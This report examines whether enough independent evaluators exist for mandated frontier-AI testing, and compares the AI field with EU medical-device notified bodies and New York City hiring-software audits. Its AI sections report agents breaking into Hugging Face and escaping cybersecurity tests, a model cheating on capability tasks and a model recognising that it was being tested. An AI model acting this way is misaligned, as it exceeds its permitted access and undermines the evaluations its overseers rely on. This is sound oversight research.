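Very few organisations can test a frontier model before its release. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time staff between them. More than 100 were at the UK's AI Security Institute, which isn't for hire. Several of the people who made this estimate work for evaluators, so they know the field well but would also gain if developers spent more on evaluation.

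### The evaluators

Developers' reports show which outside evaluators have tested their models recently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Gray Swan as outside testers. Anthropic had the institute test Claude Opus 5's hacking skills. Anthropic also reported that METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, tested how far Claude Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, could automate AI research.

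The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The table combines these reports with Brundage and colleagues' survey and the evaluators' own accounts. "Unknown" means that none of them gives the figure.

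| Organisation | Main risk area | Staff | Funding | Recent work with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control | 25 technical and 7 operations, plus leadership and policy staff | Donations, some public money, free use of developers' models | Ten published projects, March to November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by models | About 15–20 | Unknown | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
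| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026; GPT-5, 2025 |
| SecureBio | Biological weapons | Unknown | Unknown | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Transluce | Evaluations that examine a model's internal workings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gray Swan | Attacks that get past safeguards | Unknown | Unknown | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, safeguards, model behaviour | More than 100 technical | Government, £66 million a year | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
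| US CAISI | National security | Unknown, but far fewer resources than the UK institute | Government, amount unknown | Agreements with five developers |

The list is probably incomplete. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, according to Brundage and colleagues. FAR.AI and Haize Labs also test safeguards, and staff from Redwood Research joined METR on two projects at OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's founders include RAND, Princeton HAL, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and AVERI, but membership doesn't show that an organisation has tested an unreleased model.

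The work is also concentrated on a few developers. METR's *Updates* and two longer reports show that six of its ten projects concerned only Anthropic, three concerned only OpenAI, and one covered both companies along with Google and Meta. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI used outside assessors less consistently. The researchers knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. A requirement covering every frontier developer would therefore add several companies that have given evaluators little work so far.

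### What evaluators see and who controls the report

Evaluators with black-box access can only ask a model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access lets them study its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, internal documents and other material related to the model.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. According to Brundage and colleagues, even those with the most access had received little more than some written reasoning, versions of models that don't refuse harmful requests, a few internal documents, private assurances from companies and a single staff interview.

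METR, at least, got deeper access in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI later let a METR employee and a Redwood employee spend three weeks on a similar test of its monitoring.

Apollo had far less time with GPT-6 Astra, testing a near-final version for three days and seeing the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo didn't consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI published these findings in its system card, without stating how many people Apollo used or whether it paid them.

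OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also reproduces parts of its contracts, which make the evaluator's results and the contract's terms confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before the evaluator publishes research based on the work. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

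METR accepted a similar condition when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. Still, METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

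Another METR project followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the evidence. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

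METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) values the free model use in that investigation at about $400,000. METR took no other payment. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators could say whether they thought a redaction was important, and they reported that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

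The most independent terms came in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between mid-February and mid-March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. The companies could redact their own secrets but had no right to approve the final report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also discloses a large concession. Until a company agreed to the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without the public knowing, even if it left because it disliked METR's private findings.

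In some engagements, the outside evaluator does no testing. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published a review. A review like this takes less time and access than an evaluation. It can catch weak reasoning and unjustified redactions, but the reviewer largely depends on evidence the developer collected.

### How many people the requirements would take

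The requirements can be roughly estimated to create demand for 96 evaluations and eight compliance audits a year. This assumes that they cover eight companies: the six signatories of the White House accord, plus Amazon and Mistral AI, which signed the EU's Code. It also assumes that each company releases three major models a year, about OpenAI's pace in 2026, and that every release needs an evaluation for each of the Code's four risks. Each company needs one compliance audit a year, however many models it releases.

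Evaluators can't spend the whole year on engagements because they also have to develop tests, do research and wait for developers to give them access. We assume that each person has 22 weeks a year for engagements, half of a 44-week working year. The sizes of the engagements below are also assumptions.

| Kind of work | Number a year | People × weeks for each | Total person-weeks | Staff needed |
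|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light compliance audit | 8 | 5 × 8 | 320 | 15 |
| Short evaluation | 96 | 2 × 3 | 576 | 26 |
| Evaluation with the Code's 20 business days of testing | 96 | 4 × 6 | 2,304 | 105 |
| Deep evaluation lasting three months | 96 | 6 × 13 | 7,488 | 340 |

The third row allows two weeks for preparation and writing on top of the Code's four weeks of testing.

The number of people available is less certain. METR lists 25 technical staff, and Apollo has at most about 20 people. If the other private evaluators have 55 technical staff between them, which is a guess, the total comes to 100.

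On these assumptions, compliance audits are easy to staff because they need 15 people, most of whom could be ordinary auditors. Short evaluations would also be manageable. Two people for three weeks is roughly what METR and Redwood spent testing OpenAI's monitoring, and much longer than Apollo had with Astra.

Evaluations on the Code's timetable would need slightly more evaluators than there are, even if nobody fell ill or resigned. Deep evaluations would need more than three times as many as there are. Brundage and colleagues didn't calculate numbers but reached a similar conclusion. They thought outside organisations could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower levels of assurance, but couldn't immediately do so at the highest.

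The result depends heavily on which models need testing. If the Code's exemption for similar models removed half the evaluations, the number of people needed in the third row would fall to 52. Limiting deep evaluations to one flagship per company each year would cut the number in the last row to about 113. If there are 200 private evaluators, they appear to be more than enough for the Code's timetable, but deep evaluations of every release would still require 140 more.

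Particular fields also have shortages that the total doesn't show. On the Code's timetable, each of the four risks needs about 26 people. METR could almost cover loss of control by itself, but its staff can't simply switch to biology. SecureBio is the only biological specialist in the table, and its size is unknown. None of the private evaluators in the table specialises in harmful manipulation. Apollo studies whether models deceive their users and developers, which only partly overlaps with whether they can manipulate the public.

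Launches that fall close together make this worse. A team of 12 biologists and testers could run three evaluations at once, in groups of four. If four developers plan launches for the same month, one must wait or go without an evaluation, and a signatory of the EU Code might then claim the exception for developers that searched for an evaluator and failed to find one. The same team may have nothing to test two months later.

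Developers can't hire METR's 25 people in the ordinary sense either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. A developer could ask METR to work for free, but couldn't secure its time by offering more money. Without METR, the assumed supply falls to 75 people. A legal requirement to buy evaluations would also do little to help METR grow, because donations fund it.

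### Why the supply grows slowly

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but as a non-profit it can't offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing developer. Governments have a harder time hiring. Brundage and colleagues note that most struggle to build and keep enough technical expertise, and that agencies can't match private salaries.

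Money doesn't seem to be METR's main problem at the moment. METR (2025) thought each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million well in 2026. By August it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Even if that money has to last several years, METR can probably afford more good researchers than it can find. Smaller evaluators may be much shorter of cash.

Computing costs could keep those smaller evaluators out. The Hugging Face investigation used $400,000 of free model access, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for the entire price of a light assessment. An evaluator that had to pay for that access would need to charge far more or test less.

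Some tests require more than free credits. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to cause harm. It asked outsiders to review these experiments rather than repeat them, because it considered the necessary infrastructure and expertise uncommon outside major AI companies.

Security takes up staff time as well as money. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). This means managers can't freely move people onto a project that falls behind. METR has reason to be careful, since attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A new evaluator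 has to pay for such protection before its first customer will trust it.

Security clearances further limit the supply of evaluators for weapons risks. Governments classify much of what they know about nuclear weapons, so an evaluator without cleared staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or just wrong. Private firms usually need a government to sponsor a clearance, which gives public institutes an advantage. Many clearances are also open only to citizens, which makes it hard for a British evaluator, for example, to take on the most sensitive American work.

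Evaluators also risk causing the harm they are looking for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Claude models got out of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and into three organisations' systems, and Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its outside partner, Irregular, that had left the tests connected to the internet. A lawsuit over such an accident could ruin a small evaluator. Researchers who test a developer's defences as ordinary users may also have to break its terms of service, so Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for careful, good-faith work.

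Hiring more evaluators wouldn't fix the short testing windows. Developers have rarely given evaluators access more than a few weeks before a launch, and often for only a few days. Evaluators can lose much of that time to software faults, low usage limits, or changes to the model during the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the AI Security Institute couldn't verify that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, because it didn't get access to that version in time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked, even though the institute had the expertise and an agreement to test the model.

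### Accounting firms, security firms and AI tools

Accounting and cybersecurity firms could supply most of the 15 people needed for light compliance audits. Some leading developers already use conventional security auditors for SOC 2 reports. If one person in each team of five had to understand frontier AI, the eight audits would need about three such specialists in total.

The same firms are less help with evaluations. Firms that test companies' defences by trying to break in could probably learn to judge a model's hacking ability, because they already employ hackers. A large accounting firm would have to compete with other evaluators to recruit biologists and specialists in model behaviour. It could act as lead auditor and subcontract the testing, which would relieve the specialists of some paperwork without increasing their number.

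AI tools could do more to increase capacity. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not have read all 1,300 long records in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. METR has released its software for running tests on a large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

But those agents were often unreliable, and the investigators listed their dependence on them as a limitation. METR's wider research suggests that unreliability will be a particular problem for evaluation. It found that by early 2026, when progress was easy to check, AI agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or an understanding of an opponent. Agents have improved since then, but evaluators still need a way to tell when an agent has missed something.

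METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why people remain a bottleneck even when software runs the tests. METR wanted to estimate the length of software tasks that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The model cheated often, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. It was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, if the affected attempts were ignored. Software could produce all three estimates quickly, but METR needed experienced evaluators to decide that none of them was reliable.

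If AI tools halved the human time needed for every deep evaluation, the number of people needed would fall from 340 to 170, still well above the assumed supply of 100. The tools would have to save about 70% of that time to close the gap, and developers would probably use similar tools to release models faster. An evaluator also has a conflict of interest if it relies on a developer's model to analyse that developer's behaviour, because it is trusting part of what it is supposed to examine.

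### Who would pass a strict independence test

The table lists six private evaluators. If a law excluded any organisation that took money from a frontier developer, METR would clearly qualify, because it accepts neither fees from the companies nor donations from their employees. It is unclear whether the other five would qualify, because OpenAI doesn't disclose which other assessors decline its money. In the worst case, only METR's 25 people would remain of the assumed 100, with no specialist in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

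Free model use is harder to classify. METR says it receives a significant amount, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A ban on all benefits from developers would exclude METR too, perhaps leaving no eligible evaluators. A more sensible rule would exempt the model use that an assessment needs and count the rest as income, although METR might then fail a strict test that it now passes.

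Several evaluators may also depend on the same funders. METR's donors include Longview Philanthropy and backers recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the same few donors supported most evaluators, a change in their priorities could shrink the field quickly, and developers could question whether two evaluators' findings were independent of each other. Public money causes a similar problem, because the AI Security Institute helps fund METR and also tests some of the same companies' models. METR also has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. If a developer appointed METR under the Code, the Office would have to judge the independence and qualifications of its own adviser.

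A ban on reviewing one's own work might exclude METR from some compliance audits. METR helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, which most large developers have since adopted, and in late 2025 it still planned to advise companies on their frameworks. The Illinois law does not expressly ban self-review, and a developer might find METR's knowledge of its framework convenient.

Rules on former employees of AI developers could remove evaluators from every organisation. If one in four of the 100 evaluators had worked for a frontier developer within the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period covering all developers would cut the pool to 75. A narrower rule that only barred evaluators from assessing their own former employer would let most of those 25 keep working. Public institutes also recruit from developers. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as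 CAISI's director after four days, according to Axios, which gave no reason.

METR takes no fees from developers, so even the strictest financial rule wouldn't remove the pressure it describes, which comes from needing good relations with developers to get access. METR acknowledged that this affected the four-company pilot. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this influenced their drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions in both reports. The only way to relieve this pressure is to give evaluators access that a developer can't withdraw.

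## EU medical devices: a mandate with too few approved assessors

Frontier AI developers can largely decide how much an outsider sees, but a company that makes pacemakers or breast implants can't sell them in the EU without a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body. This system dates from the 1990s. Weak assessors let a French manufacturer sell fraudulent implants for years, and when the EU tightened its rules in response, too few assessors won approval to do the work.

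### How notified bodies work

EU law sorts medical devices into four risk classes. Manufacturers can generally sell the simplest products, such as sticking plasters, without outside approval. For the higher classes, the European Commission (2025) says a manufacturer must involve a notified body before it can use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU requirements.

The manufacturer picks a notified body, applies, signs a contract and pays the fee. The body audits the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. For riskier devices, it also reviews the device's technical file, including the clinical evidence. The quality system audit resembles a compliance audit of an AI developer. The file review is closer to a model evaluation, although the body relies heavily on the manufacturer's own tests.

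A member state must designate a body for particular kinds of device before it can do any of this, and then monitors its work. Unlike an AI developer in Illinois, a device manufacturer has to choose from an approved list. But the manufacturer still pays its assessor and can switch to another.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it filled its breast implants with silicone approved for medical use. But for years it filled many of them with industrial silicone. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

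The auditors always announced their visits, which gave PIP time to hide what it was doing, and no laboratory tested the implants. The French regulator eventually noticed that an unusual number were rupturing and recalled them in March 2010. (An EU scientific committee later found no convincing medical reason to remove intact ones.) Notified bodies already had the power to visit unannounced, but the Commission found they had never used it.

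Women with the implants sued TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, though they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). In 2021 a Paris appeal court cleared the company of liability towards many of the plaintiffs, according to its own statement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (TÜV Rheinland, 2021). So an assessor could arguably do everything the law required and still miss a fraud on this scale.

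Other notified bodies had problems too. From 2013, joint teams from the Commission and several member states inspected bodies in 22 countries. They found between 5 and 20 breaches of the rules in every inspection. The most common problems were poor evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of clinical evidence and inadequate sampling of technical files. At one body, a check of 689 certificates led to 45 suspensions and 18 withdrawals, according to EU Reporter.

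Even after the scandal, surprise visits were rare. Of 22 bodies inspected in the year to February 2014, only five had made any. Another 14 had a contractual right to make them but hadn't used it. Competition may partly explain this, because a body that made surprise visits risked losing clients to one that didn't.

### Stricter rules and fewer bodies

In September 2013 the Commission made joint inspections compulsory before a member state could designate a notified body. Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013) put the number of notified bodies at "80-odd" that month. Some then stopped certifying devices because of the tougher requirements, according to *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* (2015), a notice from the Swiss regulator Swissmedic.

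The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, demanded stronger clinical evidence from manufacturers and closer oversight of notified bodies, and it required every existing body to apply for designation again. The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By then member states had approved only a fraction of the previous number of notified bodies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the average time to designate a body as 842 days, based on data from December 2021.

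The number of bodies in the table comes from *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association. The other figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded. Applications and certificates are running totals for October of each year, except in 2021, when the data were collected in September.

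| Year | Bodies designated under the regulation | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | No survey yet | No survey yet |
| 2021 | 25 | 3,920 | 502 |
| 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 |

The number of bodies nearly tripled in five years but never returned to 80. The comparison is rough because the figure of 80 may include bodies that assessed only a few simple products.

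A government that counted approved assessors would also have greatly overestimated how much work they could do. Of the 41 bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. Half had no more than about 22 full-time employees working on assessments. The Austrian institute found that 13 of the 52 bodies hadn't yet issued any certificates of the more demanding kind, which covers both a company's quality system and a specific product.

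### Queues, and who caused them

Only part of the gap between applications and certificates is backlog. By February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications, but 9,724 of them were for changes to certificates they already held. They had withdrawn some of the others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

Waits were still long. Among bodies that had issued certificates for a quality system alone, 62% said a new one usually took 13 to 18 months. For certificates covering both a quality system and a product, half said 13 to 18 months and another 41% said longer. These times start at the signing of the contract, which came at least two months after the application in about a third of cases.

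Manufacturers caused some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said that most applications arrived with all the required documents, and a body can't finish its review until it receives any missing clinical data. In January 2023 the Commission blamed both sides, saying that notified bodies had too little capacity and that many manufacturers weren't ready.

Lack of resources made up about 6% of the reasons notified bodies reported for refusing applications, while 30% were that the device was outside the scope of the body's designation. The first figure probably understates the shortage, because a busy body can make a client wait instead of refusing. The second suggests that some manufacturers had trouble finding a body approved for their kind of device, even when other bodies had time.

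### The deadline moves

Certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire by 26 May 2024. In January 2023, when there were 36 notified bodies, the Commission counted 21,376 certificates that would expire before that date, 17,095 of them in the last five months. The notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

Without a certificate, manufacturers would have had to stop selling the devices, and hospitals could have run short of them. The Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time, and the EU agreed within three months. Manufacturers got until the end of 2027 to have higher-risk devices certified and until the end of 2028 for the rest, provided they had taken steps towards certification under the new rules. The final text states that notified bodies still didn't have enough capacity (Council of the European Union, 2023).

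The notified bodies' forecast was fairly accurate. They had issued 6,978 certificates by February 2024 and 8,900 by June, so the original deadline would have forced thousands of products off the market.

Legislators also extended the deadlines in the rules for diagnostic tests, such as HIV tests, in 2022 and again in 2024, and the last now falls at the end of 2029, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025).

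The extensions kept useful devices available but compromised safety. Some products can stay on sale until 2028 with certificates issued under the old system, which failed to catch PIP's faulty breast implants. The EU had to keep relying on these old assessments because so few assessors met its new, higher standards.

### Layoffs after the shortage

By 2025 many notified bodies had too little work. Team-NB's members cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their contractors by 21%, the first such fall in more than ten years. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the association's warning that some bodies may have to close. Training an assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so notified bodies couldn't rebuild their staff quickly if applications picked up.

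Manufacturers had reasons to wait, because the extensions gave them until 2027 or 2028 and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) could lead to simpler rules. The proposal would keep notified bodies and strengthen their oversight, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). Parliament plans to vote on its position in early 2027, and Team-NB expects applications to keep falling until legislators vote on the changes.

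A mandate does not guarantee a stable profession. Notified bodies hired and trained people to meet a deadline, and some of those people lost their jobs after legislators moved the deadline. An AI evaluator that expanded for the Illinois audits in 2028 would run a similar risk if a federal scheme replaced those audits.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, though not for the general-purpose models that the Code of Practice covers. Most of this work involves AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as software that helps a doctor read scans. The Act also lists other high-risk uses separately, and only one of them, biometrics (which includes face recognition), may currently require a notified body.

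Article 31 of the Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the rules on independence and competence. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its managers and assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems. The article also bars them from other work that could compromise their judgment, and specifically mentions consulting.

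The body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI. It can subcontract, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the subcontractor's work. It also needs suitable cybersecurity measures and liability insurance.

These rules are much firmer than the Illinois tests. The hypothetical security firm that advised its own audit client could well pass in Illinois, but it would very probably fail both the staffing and the consulting rules in Article 31. The most important difference is that a public authority applies the rules before the assessor starts work. But Article 31 does not limit how much of a body's income can come from one client.

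Amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 also define what each designation covers. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), authorities use one set of codes for the product or biometric use and another for the underlying AI technology. A customer should then be able to see whether a body is approved to assess a particular system.

### Few bodies, late standards

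Member states had probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act by late 2026, though the exact number is unclear. Countries had to name the authorities responsible for the Act by 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. A notified body can't be approved to assess AI-enabled medical devices until its country appoints an authority to approve it, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries had been slow to do so.

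The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Systems on the list of high-risk uses, including biometrics, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Legislators mainly blamed late technical standards and guidance, along with the slow creation of national authorities. They also mentioned delays in setting up "conformity assessment frameworks at national level", which would include the system for approving notified bodies. They did not cite a shortage of assessors, although they had cited one for medical devices in 2023.

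The two causes are related, though. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows official standards in full, but the AI Act allows this only if standards or common specifications also cover the Act's own requirements. Until they exist, more companies need a notified body, and those bodies have less to assess them against. DNV, a Norwegian notified body, told Medical Device Network that standards were still emerging and that its sector's capacity was already stretched. Stretched capacity is hard to reconcile with Team-NB's layoffs, unless the shortage is of particular skills. A body could easily have more hip implant experts than it needs while lacking enough people who understand machine learning.

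Under the amendments, notified bodies that already assess products can check AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already confirmed that they meet Article 31's main tests of independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. They may also be able to use a single application for the AI Act and their product law, but only if the product law provides for one.

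These shortcuts matter because the ordinary route could be too slow. If an AI designation took 842 days, a body would have had to apply by April 2026, three months before legislators passed the amendments, to be ready for the product rules. To assess biometrics, it would have had to apply by mid-August 2025, when most countries had barely chosen an authority. Designations may go faster this time because existing bodies can reuse their documents, but the temporary power doesn't extend to biometrics.

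In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the Act's requirements would no longer apply directly. Notified bodies must therefore decide whether to hire machine-learning specialists without knowing whether the proposal will pass.

### How far the comparison goes

Slow approval would be at least as serious a problem for frontier AI. If Illinois had set up a licensing board on the day the governor signed its law, and the board had taken as long as the EU takes on average to designate a device assessor, it would have approved its first auditor in late October 2028, almost ten months after developers must start hiring auditors. Both fields also depend on scarce specialists.

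PIP fraudulently got approval for one gel and sold another, and an AI developer could similarly have one version of a model tested and release a different one. Even without dishonesty, an evaluator may not get the final version in time, as happened with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Reading the developer's documents more carefully wouldn't have solved the problem.

However, AI evaluation could involve far fewer companies and need many more people for each one. Team-NB's members have about 13,100 device manufacturers as clients and the equivalent of roughly 4,100 full-time assessors, including contractors, or about one for every three clients. Deep evaluations of every major release by eight frontier developers could take 340 people, or more than 40 for each developer.

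A notified body with hundreds of clients can lose one over a harsh report and stay in business, but an AI evaluator with three clients may not. Strict fee rules are therefore easier to impose on notified bodies, and copying notified bodies' rules would not by itself make AI evaluators equally independent. But with only eight or so developers, a regulator could assign evaluators to each one or fund the work through a levy, which would be far harder with 13,000 manufacturers.

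A medical device can't be sold without a certificate, so the shortage of assessors led to queues and then a public decision to move the deadline. The EU Code, by contrast, lets an AI developer release its model anyway if its search for an evaluator fails. This spares developers and their customers the delay, but it puts much less pressure on legislators to increase the supply of evaluators.

Frontier models change too quickly for their developers to wait as long as device makers do. A hip implant may stay on sale for many years, so its manufacturer can plan around an 18-month assessment. A developer that releases three major models a year would release four or five in that time.

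## Hiring software and large online platforms: audits that are already compulsory

Makers of medical devices in the EU often waited more than a year for a certificate because there were too few approved assessors. Employers in New York City and the largest online platforms in the EU must also hire outsiders, to audit algorithms. Auditors for both appeared quickly, partly because they don't need official approval first. The results show whether the available auditors also provide real scrutiny.

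### A bias audit in New York City

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the software.

Most of the audit is arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If the software passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.7. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and it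 doesn't test whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on the issues in the audit. They exclude anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the software. They also exclude anyone who works for the employer or the software's vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

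The definition requires no training, experience or professional membership, so someone who would fail the Illinois test of competence could audit hiring software in New York City. The city's rules on independence are firmer than the Illinois Act in one respect, because they clearly stop people from auditing a product they helped to build.

The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An audit can leave out data from particular periods if it discloses the omission.

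With so few requirements, a market formed easily. AI Audits USA cites an academic study of published reports in which two firms, Holistic AI and DCI Consulting, had each done about 20% of the audits and a third, BABL AI, about 16%. Much of the work can also be automated. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the required tests. They also warn of problems with the data and metrics that the law relies on, which automating the tests won't fix.

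### Few audits, and no way to tell why

Very few employers posted audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires, searching as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. A crowd-sourced tracker had found only 25 companies with posted reports by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

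The other 373 employers in the study did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software. Others may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only if the software's score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the score and a manager's opinion equal weight can decide that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone.

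An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no hiring software, uses software that is exempt, or is hiding something. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". This uncertainty also makes the posted audits hard to interpret. Nearly all showed impact ratios above 0.8, which could mean most hiring software is fair by this measure, or that employers with worse results decided the law didn't apply to them.

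Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed widely about what made an auditor legitimate. The law's vague definition left auditors, vendors and employers to decide this among themselves, without any say from job applicants.

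Applicants could rarely benefit from the published audits, although publication was meant to help them. Columbia News Service reported that most of the employers that complied buried the information among other disclosures or wrote it in technical and legal jargon. Consumer Reports, which helped with the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

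### The city finds one problem in 32 companies

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

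The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit. Complaints can't expose these employers, since applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

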